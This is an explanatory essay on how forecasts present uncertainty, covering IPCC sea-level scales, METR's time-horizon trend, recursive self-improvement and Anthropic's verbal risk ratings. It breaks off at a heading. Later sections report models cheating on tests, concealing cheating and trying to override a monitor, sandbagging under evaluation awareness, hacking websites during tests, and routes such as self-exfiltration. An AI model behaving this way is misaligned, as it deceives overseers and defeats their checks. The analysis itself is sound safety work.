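The 2021 report used probability boxes to combine competing distributions without averaging them. If one model's range from the 17th to the 83rd percentile is 0.4 to 0.8 metres and another's is 0.6 to 1.5 metres, the box runs from the lowest figure to the highest, 0.4 to 1.5 metres, and each model has at least 66% of its probability inside it. The box gets wider as the models disagree more, whereas an average would hide the disagreement.

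One set of boxes has medium confidence, and a wider set, which allows for collapsing ice cliffs, has low confidence. The effect of the cliffs is clearest in the projections for 2300 under very high emissions. The model with collapsing cliffs gave a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, and the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 metres.

They also added a dashed line to a graph in the summary for policymakers and labelled it a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". A storyline is an account of physical events that could happen together. In this one, ice shelves break up early, Antarctic ice becomes unstable and Greenland loses ice faster than projected. Under high emissions, these events would add more than one metre to sea-level rise by 2100.

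Moving the tail from a caveat to a main graph was a clear improvement, but the label "low-likelihood" is unfortunate. The IPCC defines such outcomes as those whose probability is "low or not well known", and Kopp and colleagues explain that "not well known" is the important part for the ice sheets. Someone who reads only the label will confuse an unknown probability with a small one, as the early reports did. Kopp and colleagues, who have all taken part in the IPCC's work, leave open whether planners will use the new format correctly.

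### Did the climate assessments lean towards caution?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and they may also fear that opponents will call them alarmists. In 2001, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The panel's projections at the time also left out the greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

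The errors went in both directions. Temperature and sea level both rose less than the 1990 report had predicted, and later temperature projections were about right. Brysse and colleagues rely on several earlier reviews that used some of the same observations, so the reviews provide fewer independent tests than they seem to.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls the evidence for this bias "weak tea". He thinks the examples show a preference for things scientists can quantify, and points out that some of his colleagues readily make dramatic predictions. In the 2010s, for instance, two researchers extended a curve and announced that Arctic sea ice would soon disappear. Schmidt criticised them because the claim had no physical basis, and says that fear of drama played no part.

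A fellow scientist, who signed as Stefan, replied under the post that such predictions are exceptions. He suggested that people who have lived in a stable world struggle to imagine a very different one, and that colleagues may ridicule anyone who predicts it. Writing by consensus also favours statements that many scientists can accept, which could exclude even plausible worst cases.

Both explanations fit the sea-level case, so it doesn't settle the argument. If authors add up only what they can quantify, and the processes they leave out would mostly raise sea level, their total will be too low whether or not they dislike drama. It is probably more useful for readers to know whether the missing processes would raise or lower the total than to know the authors' motives. The preference for what can be quantified can also keep a subject out of a report's main findings. *Uncertainty* argues that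 the IPCC's rules push research that authors cannot easily calibrate out of the "key findings".

### Borrowing the scales for AI

*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024) proposes that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially in position papers and writing for the public. It argues that most lay people who disagree with AI safety researchers are honestly confused, and that the IPCC's terms have survived thirty years of controversy. Egg Syntax thinks giving a numerical probability is usually even better, and recommends the terms only where authors would otherwise use undefined words.

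The scale is weakest below 1%. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, which adds a million deaths to the expected total, and a one-in-a-million chance, which adds 100. Egg Syntax treats this as the strongest objection to the proposal and suggests that actual numbers matter more at such extremes.

The IPCC's low terms also set a maximum probability without a minimum. A commenter mentioned the UK government's probability yardstick, whose ranges do not overlap. Egg Syntax preferred the IPCC's ranges, because researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than to place it between 56% and 70%. This is a good reason to use them for probable events, but an author writing about a rare disaster may want to say that its probability is at least 0.1%, which none of the low terms can express.

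Another commenter suggested putting the number in brackets after the word. Experiments with sentences from IPCC reports support this: readers agreed more closely on the meaning when the number was next to the word than when they could look it up in a table. Combined with the results of Juanchich and colleagues, this would give a phrase such as "a small probability (0.1–1%)".

An author still needs grounds for the number. Climate scientists have physical models, long measurement records and geological traces of past sea levels, and they can see within a decade or two whether a projection was too low. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI systems might escape human control, or a record of past cases to test it on. Under the IPCC's rules, authors in that position would often have to omit the likelihood term. They would instead describe the evidence and agreement, perhaps as "limited evidence,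 low agreement", and explain what the outcome depends on. For loss of control, such a description is therefore more useful than the likelihood terms that Egg Syntax proposed to borrow. Those terms suit quantities with a measured trend, such as the growth of computing power.

AI assessments could adopt two practices from the IPCC's sea-level reports without a physical model. The IPCC makes separate projections for different levels of emissions, so readers can see how much depends on what people do. An AI assessment could similarly give separate estimates for strong and weak safeguards. The 2021 report also put its low-confidence projections in the same tables as the rest, because so many users seemed to have missed the caveat in the 2013 report.

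## How do capability reports present the fastest paths of progress?

Many forecasts of very fast progress start from the measured trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, calls this length the time horizon and published its first chart of it in March 2025. The line on the chart climbs steeply, but it is least certain at its top end, which is the part that forecasters extend.

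### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes the procedure on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as each task's length. For example, if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task's length is two hours.

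METR then runs each AI model on every task six times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so for each model METR fits a logistic curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks and isn't 50% on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

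METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from its own tasks, in which some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks were in the set. It doesn't show errors that affect all the tasks, such as human times that are consistently too long. The data on human times is weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

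In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the times humans take to complete the tasks as uncertain. If those times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, because an error that doubles every horizon raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

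### What happens at the top of the scale

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The first four come from the January update. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
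| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 880 |
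| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | – |

METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model passes some tasks and fails harder ones. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. METR's estimate for the model was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also put a warning on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so "at least 16 hours" reflects the limit of the test about as much as the model's ability.

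GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks ruled out. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence on long tasks and raises the upper end of the interval to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That seems a reasonable way to assess one model, but because the assessment relies on the trend, it can't also serve as new evidence for the trend.

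METR has since added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

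### One year's growth from 16 hours

METR's January update contains three doubling times, one for each starting point of the trend line. A horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every *d* days reaches 16 × 2^(365/*d*) hours after a year.

| Doubling time | Models included | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 17-fold | 275 hours | 4,700 hours |
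| 131 days | Since 2023 | 7-fold | 110 hours | 760 hours |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 58 hours | 210 hours |

After one year, the horizon is about seven 40-hour weeks at the fastest rate and one and a half at the slowest. That gap is almost fivefold, and it grows to about 22-fold after two years, although all three rates describe the same series of models. A writer can produce a dramatic projection just by starting the trend line in 2024. That start date is defensible because the first "reasoning" models appeared that year and may have changed the pace, but it means fitting the line to fewer models.

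The table leaves out most of the uncertainty. Mythos Preview's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. After a year, the lower end with the slowest growth gives 31 hours, and the upper end with the fastest growth gives about 940, a thirtyfold gap. Even this range assumes a constant doubling time, so it excludes any slowdown or acceleration. The rates also depend on the tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's old task set and 131 with the new one, partly because the estimates for GPT-4 fell by a third or more and those for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

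None of these figures shows that a model could do seven weeks of an employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could do in two hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and does not address reliability. METR explains that it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99% horizon. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, since the 80% trend closely resembles the 50% one, but the horizons themselves are shorter.

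AI companies have begun to publish figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

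Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart are badly misleading. At 80% success, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 33 times the one from OpenAI's real work and 41 times Google's for the same models.

Naam is right that the gap is large, but 80% is a strict threshold for measuring it. Some real jobs fail because the idea was bad or the request made no sense. If more than a fifth of the jobs were like that, no model could have an 80% horizon of any length. At 50%, OpenAI's October figures suggest a horizon of very roughly two or three hours, about a quarter of the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol and presumably a smaller fraction for newer models.

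OpenAI's figures also show fast growth. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is close to METR's slowest rate or faster. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Both can be true if agents are improving mainly on tasks they used to fail almost always.

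### The feedback argument

The most extreme projections assume that AI will speed up AI research, so that progress accelerates rather than following a constant trend. Rodriguez sets out the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). If a company hands much of its coding and experiments to AI, its next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and the company has less time to check each model before that model helps build the next.

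Better models do not guarantee this outcome, because research also gets harder once people have made the easy discoveries. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the feedback is strong enough to overcome that. They describe the state of AI research by its algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Their basic condition for acceleration that sustains itself is *a* + *b* × *c* > 1, where:

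- *a* is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when algorithms are already 1% more efficient, apart from any help from AI;
- *b* is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when AI models are 1% more capable;
- *c* is the percentage by which models become more capable when algorithms are 1% more efficient.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the flow of new improvements divided by the stock of existing ones. If the stock rises by 1% and the flow rises by less than 1%, progress continues, but the growth rate falls unless the company adds staff or computing power. If the flow rises by more than 1%, every advance raises the growth rate, even with the same staff and computers.

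With the invented values *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the total is 0.7, so AI speeds up research but the acceleration does not sustain itself. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, *b* rises to 1 and the total to 1.1, which is enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The total could also fall back. Models that write code well but choose experiments badly would leave people as the bottleneck, and faster coding helps less when every experiment has to wait for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject the common assumption that an AI able to do all AI research would necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. They reserve that term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger claim than self-sustaining acceleration.

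Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loops with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, and a 15% gain makes it four times as productive. The loops therefore seemed too weak in September for self-sustaining acceleration. However, they stress that the data are poor and that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

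Seven weeks later, METR published findings from 11 weeks its researchers had spent inside Anthropic with access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

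The two results are compatible because AI can double the pace of research once without each gain producing a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues' condition also holds staff and computing power fixed, whereas METR ruled out only *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the change. However, the 9% estimate may already be out of date for Anthropic. In informal polls, staff who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about an earlier model a few months before. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a twelvefold gain for individuals alongside a twofold gain in progress suggests either exaggeration or a bottleneck elsewhere.

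Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence whether AI R&D will keep accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the published version was "missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

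### A story, a set of scenarios or a distribution

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, presents fast progress through a single detailed story in which a leading company automates its own AI research. A story shows how one event could lead to the next, and its dates let readers compare it with what happens. But each added detail makes the story less probable, even though it often makes it more convincing. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true as written. Fast progress could still be likely, because different steps could also lead to it.

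Whether the world is ahead of or behind a story also depends on which part readers check. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI's speedup of Anthropic's research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. On another measure, the world is far behind the story. Naam calculates that the horizon in *AI 2027*, at 80% success, is 111 times the one from OpenAI's real work. Neither comparison helps much in judging the story's political events.

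The OECD describes four paths to 2030 without ranking them, which avoids suggesting a single future. But readers may take the fastest path, in which AI at least matches people in cognitive tasks, as the upper limit on progress. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave three years for further progress before 2030. A planner who prepared for all four scenarios could still be unprepared for the outcome these forecasters consider most likely.

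A distribution gives a probability for each range of outcomes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes her earlier forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. She therefore gave a 20% chance to a horizon above about 40 hours, which readers couldn't have learned from the median alone.

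Forecasts of dates lose their uncertainty in the same way. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, after METR's report, all of the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They titled their post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title omits "probably" and the condition, and replaces the milestone they forecast with a more dramatic one.

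Mowshowitz found METR's report alarming, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility. He also points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the predicted dates a lot.

Even a full distribution can hide the assumptions behind it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the automated coder, a system that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up. The median moved partly because of new data. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude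 Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, which is his estimate, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the group had lost some confidence in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". They prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers. This approach doesn't require choosing a target task length, but it needs reliable figures for the speed-up, and those come from inside the AI companies.

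## What does a developer mean when it rates catastrophic risk "low"?

AI companies also hold most of the evidence about whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an overall judgement of this risk several times since October 2025. On the page where it records changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its risk reports "quantify risk", but the overall judgement is a verbal rating, a word or phrase such as "very low" without a number.

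### How the rating changed

The best-known of these ratings concerns misalignment, in which a model acts in ways that its developer would consider unacceptable. Anthropic worries that a model with access to important systems at an AI company or in a government could use this access to tamper with those systems or with people's decisions. The catastrophe could come much later. For example, a model that falsified safety research results might lead Anthropic to trust a more dangerous successor.

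Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its own policy. The second, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, followed in February 2026 and covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had judged that this model did not cross a capability threshold for automating AI research, but it found such judgements increasingly subjective and did not want to rely on them alone. The first company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) came out later that month. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview in April, and another company-wide report came out on 14 August.

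| Date | Main models | Rating for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 (both reports) | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still called it "very low". Readers can't tell whether the increase was slight or tenfold without knowing how wide a range "very low" covers.

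Anthropic also changed what it was rating, so the four ratings are only roughly comparable. In February it included "innocent mistakes" by models in high-stakes situations and looked at whether they could contribute to "catastrophic" outcomes. In April it excluded honest mistakes, which should make the risk smaller, and wrote of "significantly harmful" outcomes, which could make it larger. It also dropped two of its eight routes to harm, the ones through other AI developers and governments, because Mythos Preview was available only to selected customers. The August report includes all eight again.

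Anthropic raised the rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but that it chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain of them.

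Doubt about an argument is a sensible reason to raise a risk estimate. Suppose a risk is 0.1% if an argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it is wrong would estimate the risk at about 0.6%. If events raise that chance to 30%, the estimate rises to about 1.6%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. But a reader who sees only the change from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether Anthropic found its models more dangerous or its own reasoning less trustworthy.

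### Four risks without a scale

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* rated four risks, including misalignment. Anthropic rated the risk that AI would automate research too quickly for the world to adapt as "very low", and the risk that it would help small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It gave the highest rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", to the risk that AI would help better-resourced groups create new kinds of weapon.

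Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets no number of deaths, and it addresses legal definitions in separate documents. California's definition, for example, has a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic's "very low" rating therefore does not apply to catastrophes as California defines them, and the chance of one could be much higher.

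Anthropic also distinguishes between two kinds of risk. The first is the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems. The second is the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The second can be much larger, for instance if an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model. The summary table has one rating for each threat and doesn't label it as either kind.

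Anthropic gives only one number for the size of the misalignment threat. In a footnote, its example of the harm is an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. The increase is proportional, so a 50% increase would raise a 10% likelihood to 15%.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of a model causing such an increase. This adds 0.05 percentage points to the likelihood of the catastrophe, or one chance in 2,000. Many people would call that very low, but if the catastrophe killed a billion people, it would still add 500,000 expected deaths. Anthropic's ratings do not show whether the words describe the probability or the expected loss.

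### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic answered part of this question in August by defining risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards do not prevent. It then split the total into three parts:

- covered risk, from misalignment that arises unintentionally and does harm through one of the eight routes Anthropic lists;
- uncovered risk, from misalignment that also arises unintentionally but does harm in some other way;
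- engineered risk, from misalignment that a person or an AI system put into the model on purpose, for instance by tampering with its training data.

In two of the eight routes, a model would undermine safety research, by quietly holding back effort or by interfering with particular projects. In two more, it would help future misaligned models, through code or their training data. Another two involve escaping its developer's control, by copying itself elsewhere or by running unnoticed on Anthropic's own computers. In the last two, it would interfere with research at other AI companies or with decisions in major governments.

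Anthropic further divides the covered risk into known and unknown misalignment. Known misalignment is any kind the company has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and so would probably show up in training or tests. It is context-dependent if it would appear only in narrow circumstances that testers might miss.

The risk from each type is then a product of three factors:

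risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

In an invented example, if an event had a 20% chance of happening and would kill 10 million people without safeguards, and safeguards prevented all but 5% of those deaths, the expected number of deaths would be 100,000. Anthropic uses words instead of numbers for these quantities.

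| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low for probability and harm combined | (see previous column) | Low |

The probability of known misalignment is high because Anthropic has seen its models sometimes break rules to finish a difficult task. Anthropic considers the harm low because the models appear to be trying to do what someone asked, and it has found no sign of a larger hidden aim.

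Anthropic argues mostly that pervasive misalignment is unlikely. It has not seen severe cases in earlier models trained in similar ways. Its researchers have also deliberately trained models to misbehave, and the misbehavior was not subtle, although Anthropic is less sure of this point since the summer's incidents. It makes only a modest claim for its safeguards here. Mowshowitz thinks even that is too generous, because if pervasive misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic would be badly wrong about its own models, and its safeguards would probably have missed the problem too.

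Context-dependent misalignment is harder to rule out by testing. Anthropic argues that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do this. It is less confident in this claim than in the one about pervasive misalignment.

Mowshowitz objects that the formulas are accounting identities, which are true by definition whether or not anyone can measure the factors. That is correct, but the formulas are still useful. A critic can accept the formula, dispute one entry in the table and calculate how much difference it makes, but the calculation requires numbers.

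### What the words could add up to

If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, it covers a tenfold range. The product of two low factors can be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold range, so multiplying two ratings that each seem reasonably clear gives a much vaguer result.

The next table repeats the exercise for the whole August argument, using invented ranges: 0.1–1% for "very low", 1–10% for "low", 10–50% for "somewhat low" and 100% for "high". It measures harm as a share of a full catastrophe, and counts the one harm that Anthropic left unrated as a full catastrophe.

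| Part of the risk | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | 0.01% | 1% |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.01% | 1% |
| All covered risk | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| Uncovered risk, rated "low" | 1% | 10% |
| Engineered risk, rated "low" | 1% | 10% |
| Total | About 2% | 22.5% |

Anthropic would certainly reject 22.5%, and probably 2% as well. Presumably it means a much smaller number when it calls a whole part of the risk "low" than when it says the same of a single factor. If so, the word has at least two meanings within one argument, and readers can't tell how much they differ.

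Anthropic's argument is thin for uncovered and engineered risk, which together make up most of the total in both columns of the table. Six of its eight numbered claims are about covered risk, and the other two parts get one each. The claim about uncovered risk is essentially that Anthropic thought carefully and that the eight routes were the important ones it could find. The claim about engineered risk is that tampering would be hard to hide and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz doubts the point about motive because someone could tamper with a model for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

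He also points out that, whatever the numbers, a sum of harms cannot be smaller than one of its parts. If engineered risk is "low", the total is at least "low", regardless of the arguments about covered risk. Anthropic's view that its case probably still supported a rating of "very low" is therefore hard to reconcile with its own rating of engineered risk.

Mowshowitz, who would lean towards "medium" himself, doesn't think anyone has a strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium". Readers can't infer one from Anthropic's behaviour either. His earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described flexibility as the policy's "fundamental design principle", so a rating doesn't reliably lead to a particular action.

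In its discussion of automated research, Anthropic says it avoids giving a number because the probabilities are difficult to assess and "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Those are good reasons not to publish a single figure, but weaker reasons not to publish broad bands, such as "below 0.1%" and "0.1% to 1%", or the range of staff estimates.

### Could a model hide what it is doing?

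The 2025 pilot assessment relied partly on the limits of Claude Opus 4's abilities. The model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, so it could not carry out an elaborate plot. By April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as highly capable, if not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. That reassurance is mostly gone, so the case for low risk now depends more on whether a model could hide its behaviour.

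Anthropic's first claim in August is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Most of them rest on Anthropic having looked for a problem and not found it, which is reassuring only if the problem would have been visible.

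How strongly a passed test suggests that a model is safe depends on how many dangerous models the test would catch. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the model then passes every test. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, the tester's estimate should fall to about 1%. If they catch only 10% because dangerous models are good at hiding, it should fall only to about 9%.

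The claim matters just as much for Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm that people could still reverse would probably try many times, and that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. Monitoring would then catch at least one attempt, and staff would deal with the problem. If monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. The argument is therefore much better at ruling out long campaigns than one-off actions, as Anthropic (2025) had already recognised in the full text of the pilot report.

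Even the calculation for 50 attempts would fail if a model could tell when it was unmonitored, because it could make all its attempts then. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. When staff asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, neither mentioned the ones Anthropic was worried about. This is mildly reassuring, though a model with strong covert capabilities could have withheld its real guesses.

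In April, Anthropic had used a simpler formula that multiplied two factors, the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. It described the evidence for each as "often independent", but tests of covert capabilities contributed to both. If each chance is estimated at 5%, the product is 0.25%. If those estimates wrongly assume that the model is bad at hiding, both chances could be far higher, and at 50% each the product would be 25%, a hundred times the original estimate.

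The evidence for the claim about covert capabilities comes mostly from tests in which models did badly. They struggled to reason without writing their reasoning down, to omit things from that written reasoning, to disguise their actions and to misbehave only on selected occasions. Critics point out that a model might recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and do badly on purpose. Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them a lot, most of all when the model is dangerous.

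An experiment in the August report partly supports both sides. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any available means, then gave it coding tasks that invited cheating. It cheated significantly less when the task description presented the exercise as a test for cheating, but this framing made little difference to the version without the extra training. When researchers told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to conceal what it had done or override its monitor. Evaluation awareness can therefore hide the behaviour a test is meant to detect. However, the model often said openly in its written reasoning that it was behaving well because the test called for it.

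Anthropic's monitoring has also missed things that no model was hiding. Claude models review records of internal use, and researchers then read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. A second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the genuine alarms for two kinds of test case. Mowshowitz adds that models had unintended internet access during tests, and in three cases hacked real websites, but Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. These incidents weaken the assumption that Anthropic would notice obvious trouble quickly, though they don't refute the four-step argument, which is about internal use, not tests.

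Something similar happened with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that stop Claude from helping to build such weapons did not cover contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because it had been mistaken about its safeguards. An outside reader of the February report could not have found this mistake.

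### METR's reviews

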